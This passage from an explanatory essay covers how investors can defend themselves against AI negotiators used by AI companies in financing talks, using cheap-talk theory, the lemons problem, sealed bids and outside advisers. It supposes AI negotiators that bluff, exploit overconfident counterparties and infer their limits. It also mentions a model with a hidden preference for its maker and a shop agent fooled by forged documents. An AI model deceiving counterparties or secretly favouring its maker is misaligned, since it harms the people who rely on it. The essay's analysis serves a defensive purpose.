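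The other side doesn't have to discount everything a private AI negotiator says. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that costless messages can still carry information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. If both sides would gain from closing before the end of the year, the company has no reason to lie about wanting to. Claims about priorities may therefore remain fairly believable while claims about price and rival offers do not. The negotiator would keep more of its ability to find terms that benefit both sides than of its ability to win a larger share for the company.

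Discounting can also destroy deals. George Akerlof described how in 1970, using the market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Suppose half of AI companies are worth $130 billion to an investor and would refuse less than $120 billion, while the other half are worth $90 billion and would accept $80 billion. If their pitches are equally persuasive, the investor will pay no more than the average, $110 billion. The strong companies refuse, so the investor realises that only weak ones would accept and offers at most $90 billion. The strong companies go without funding, although any valuation between $120 billion and $130 billion would have suited both sides.

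A strong company therefore has a reason to offer evidence instead of argument, for example by letting the investor's engineers test the unreleased model. Leaders known for using an exceptionally persuasive AI would need to do this most.

All of this assumes that investors discount accurately, but neither the players in the AI-label experiment nor the Diplomacy players did so. A private AI negotiator would gain most from an investor who did not know about it or was overconfident about spotting a bluff.

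### Defences and their limits

The investor's most direct defence is to ask for proof, such as the rival's signed offer. If the offer is confidential, an auditor whom both sides trust can read it and confirm only that it is above a certain figure. The contract can also include a warranty that the company's statements are true, with compensation if they are not. These measures work well for existing facts but badly for forecasts, since nobody can warrant that next year's model will sell. A forged document can pass a careless check, as the journalists showed with Anthropic's shop agent, so the investor should confirm the offer with the rival directly. Proof does little to stop a company from misleading the investor with a selection of true facts.

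Sealed bids remove most of the opportunity for persuasion. Each investor submits one figure without further talks, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the investor bids its limit of $120 billion and its rival bids $118 billion, the valuation is $118 billion, however persuasive the company's negotiator is. In a negotiation, a company with a real $118 billion offer from the rival would have got $119 billion if it had split the remaining $2 billion evenly with the investor.

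This defence fails if there is only one bidder. The company could pretend to have others, so the bidders need an independent person to run the process and confirm how many there are. The company must also agree to the procedure, and a company that gains from negotiating may refuse. Sealed bids are better suited to a government buying AI services, which can set the procedure itself, than to an investor trying to get into a popular financing. They work best when price is the main term, because bids that combine valuation, vetoes and board seats are hard to rank without going back to negotiating.

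More time lets the other side check claims, consult colleagues and reconsider after a persuasive meeting. But in the bargaining models, delay hurts the less patient side most. An investor who fears losing its place to a competitor may not be able to wait, and a company that expects awkward questions has a reason to set a short deadline. Longer talks also give a persuasive negotiator more chances to change the other side's mind. An investor benefits most from extra time if it uses that time to check particular claims and hears no new arguments in the meantime.

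Outside advisers can independently estimate value, as the investment bank Moelis did for Delaware's attorney general. That limits how far a persuasive account can shift the valuation. But advisers who earn their fee only if a deal closes have a reason to accept doubtful claims, and they may know little more than their client about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

Some of them may also rely on the company's own products. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for Wall Street's technology budgets, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026), so an investor's bank could analyse OpenAI's shares with OpenAI's software.

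That is also the main difficulty with using one's own AI model. *When AI Joins the Table* and *PieArena* suggest that a public model with good instructions would probably close much of the gap. But an investor who typed its reservation price into a chatbot would be trusting whoever ran the chatbot. If that was the company it was negotiating with, the investor would depend on the company's privacy promises and on the model having no hidden preference for its maker, another danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. A model from a competing company, or one that the investor can download and run on its own computers, avoids the problem but is somewhat less capable.

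Software that checks for lies would help little in a financing, where most lies would be about facts and forecasts rather than promises. Even in the human Diplomacy games that Wongkamjan and colleagues used, only 286 of the 842 lies were false promises about moves. The others included false excuses, pretended loyalty and withheld information.

None of these defences stops the negotiator from working out the other side's limit. The investor gives clues about its limit through its questions, the pace of its concessions and the prices it paid in earlier deals. Discounting the company's claims does not hide these clues. A model that inferred the $120 billion limit from them could advise the company to stand firm at $119 billion.

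An investor can protect itself by deciding its terms in advance, saying little and sending a negotiator who can offer at most, say, $114 billion. The negotiator can't concede more than that or reveal a higher limit she doesn't know about. But if a real rival then offers $118 billion, the investor loses a deal it would have been glad to make.
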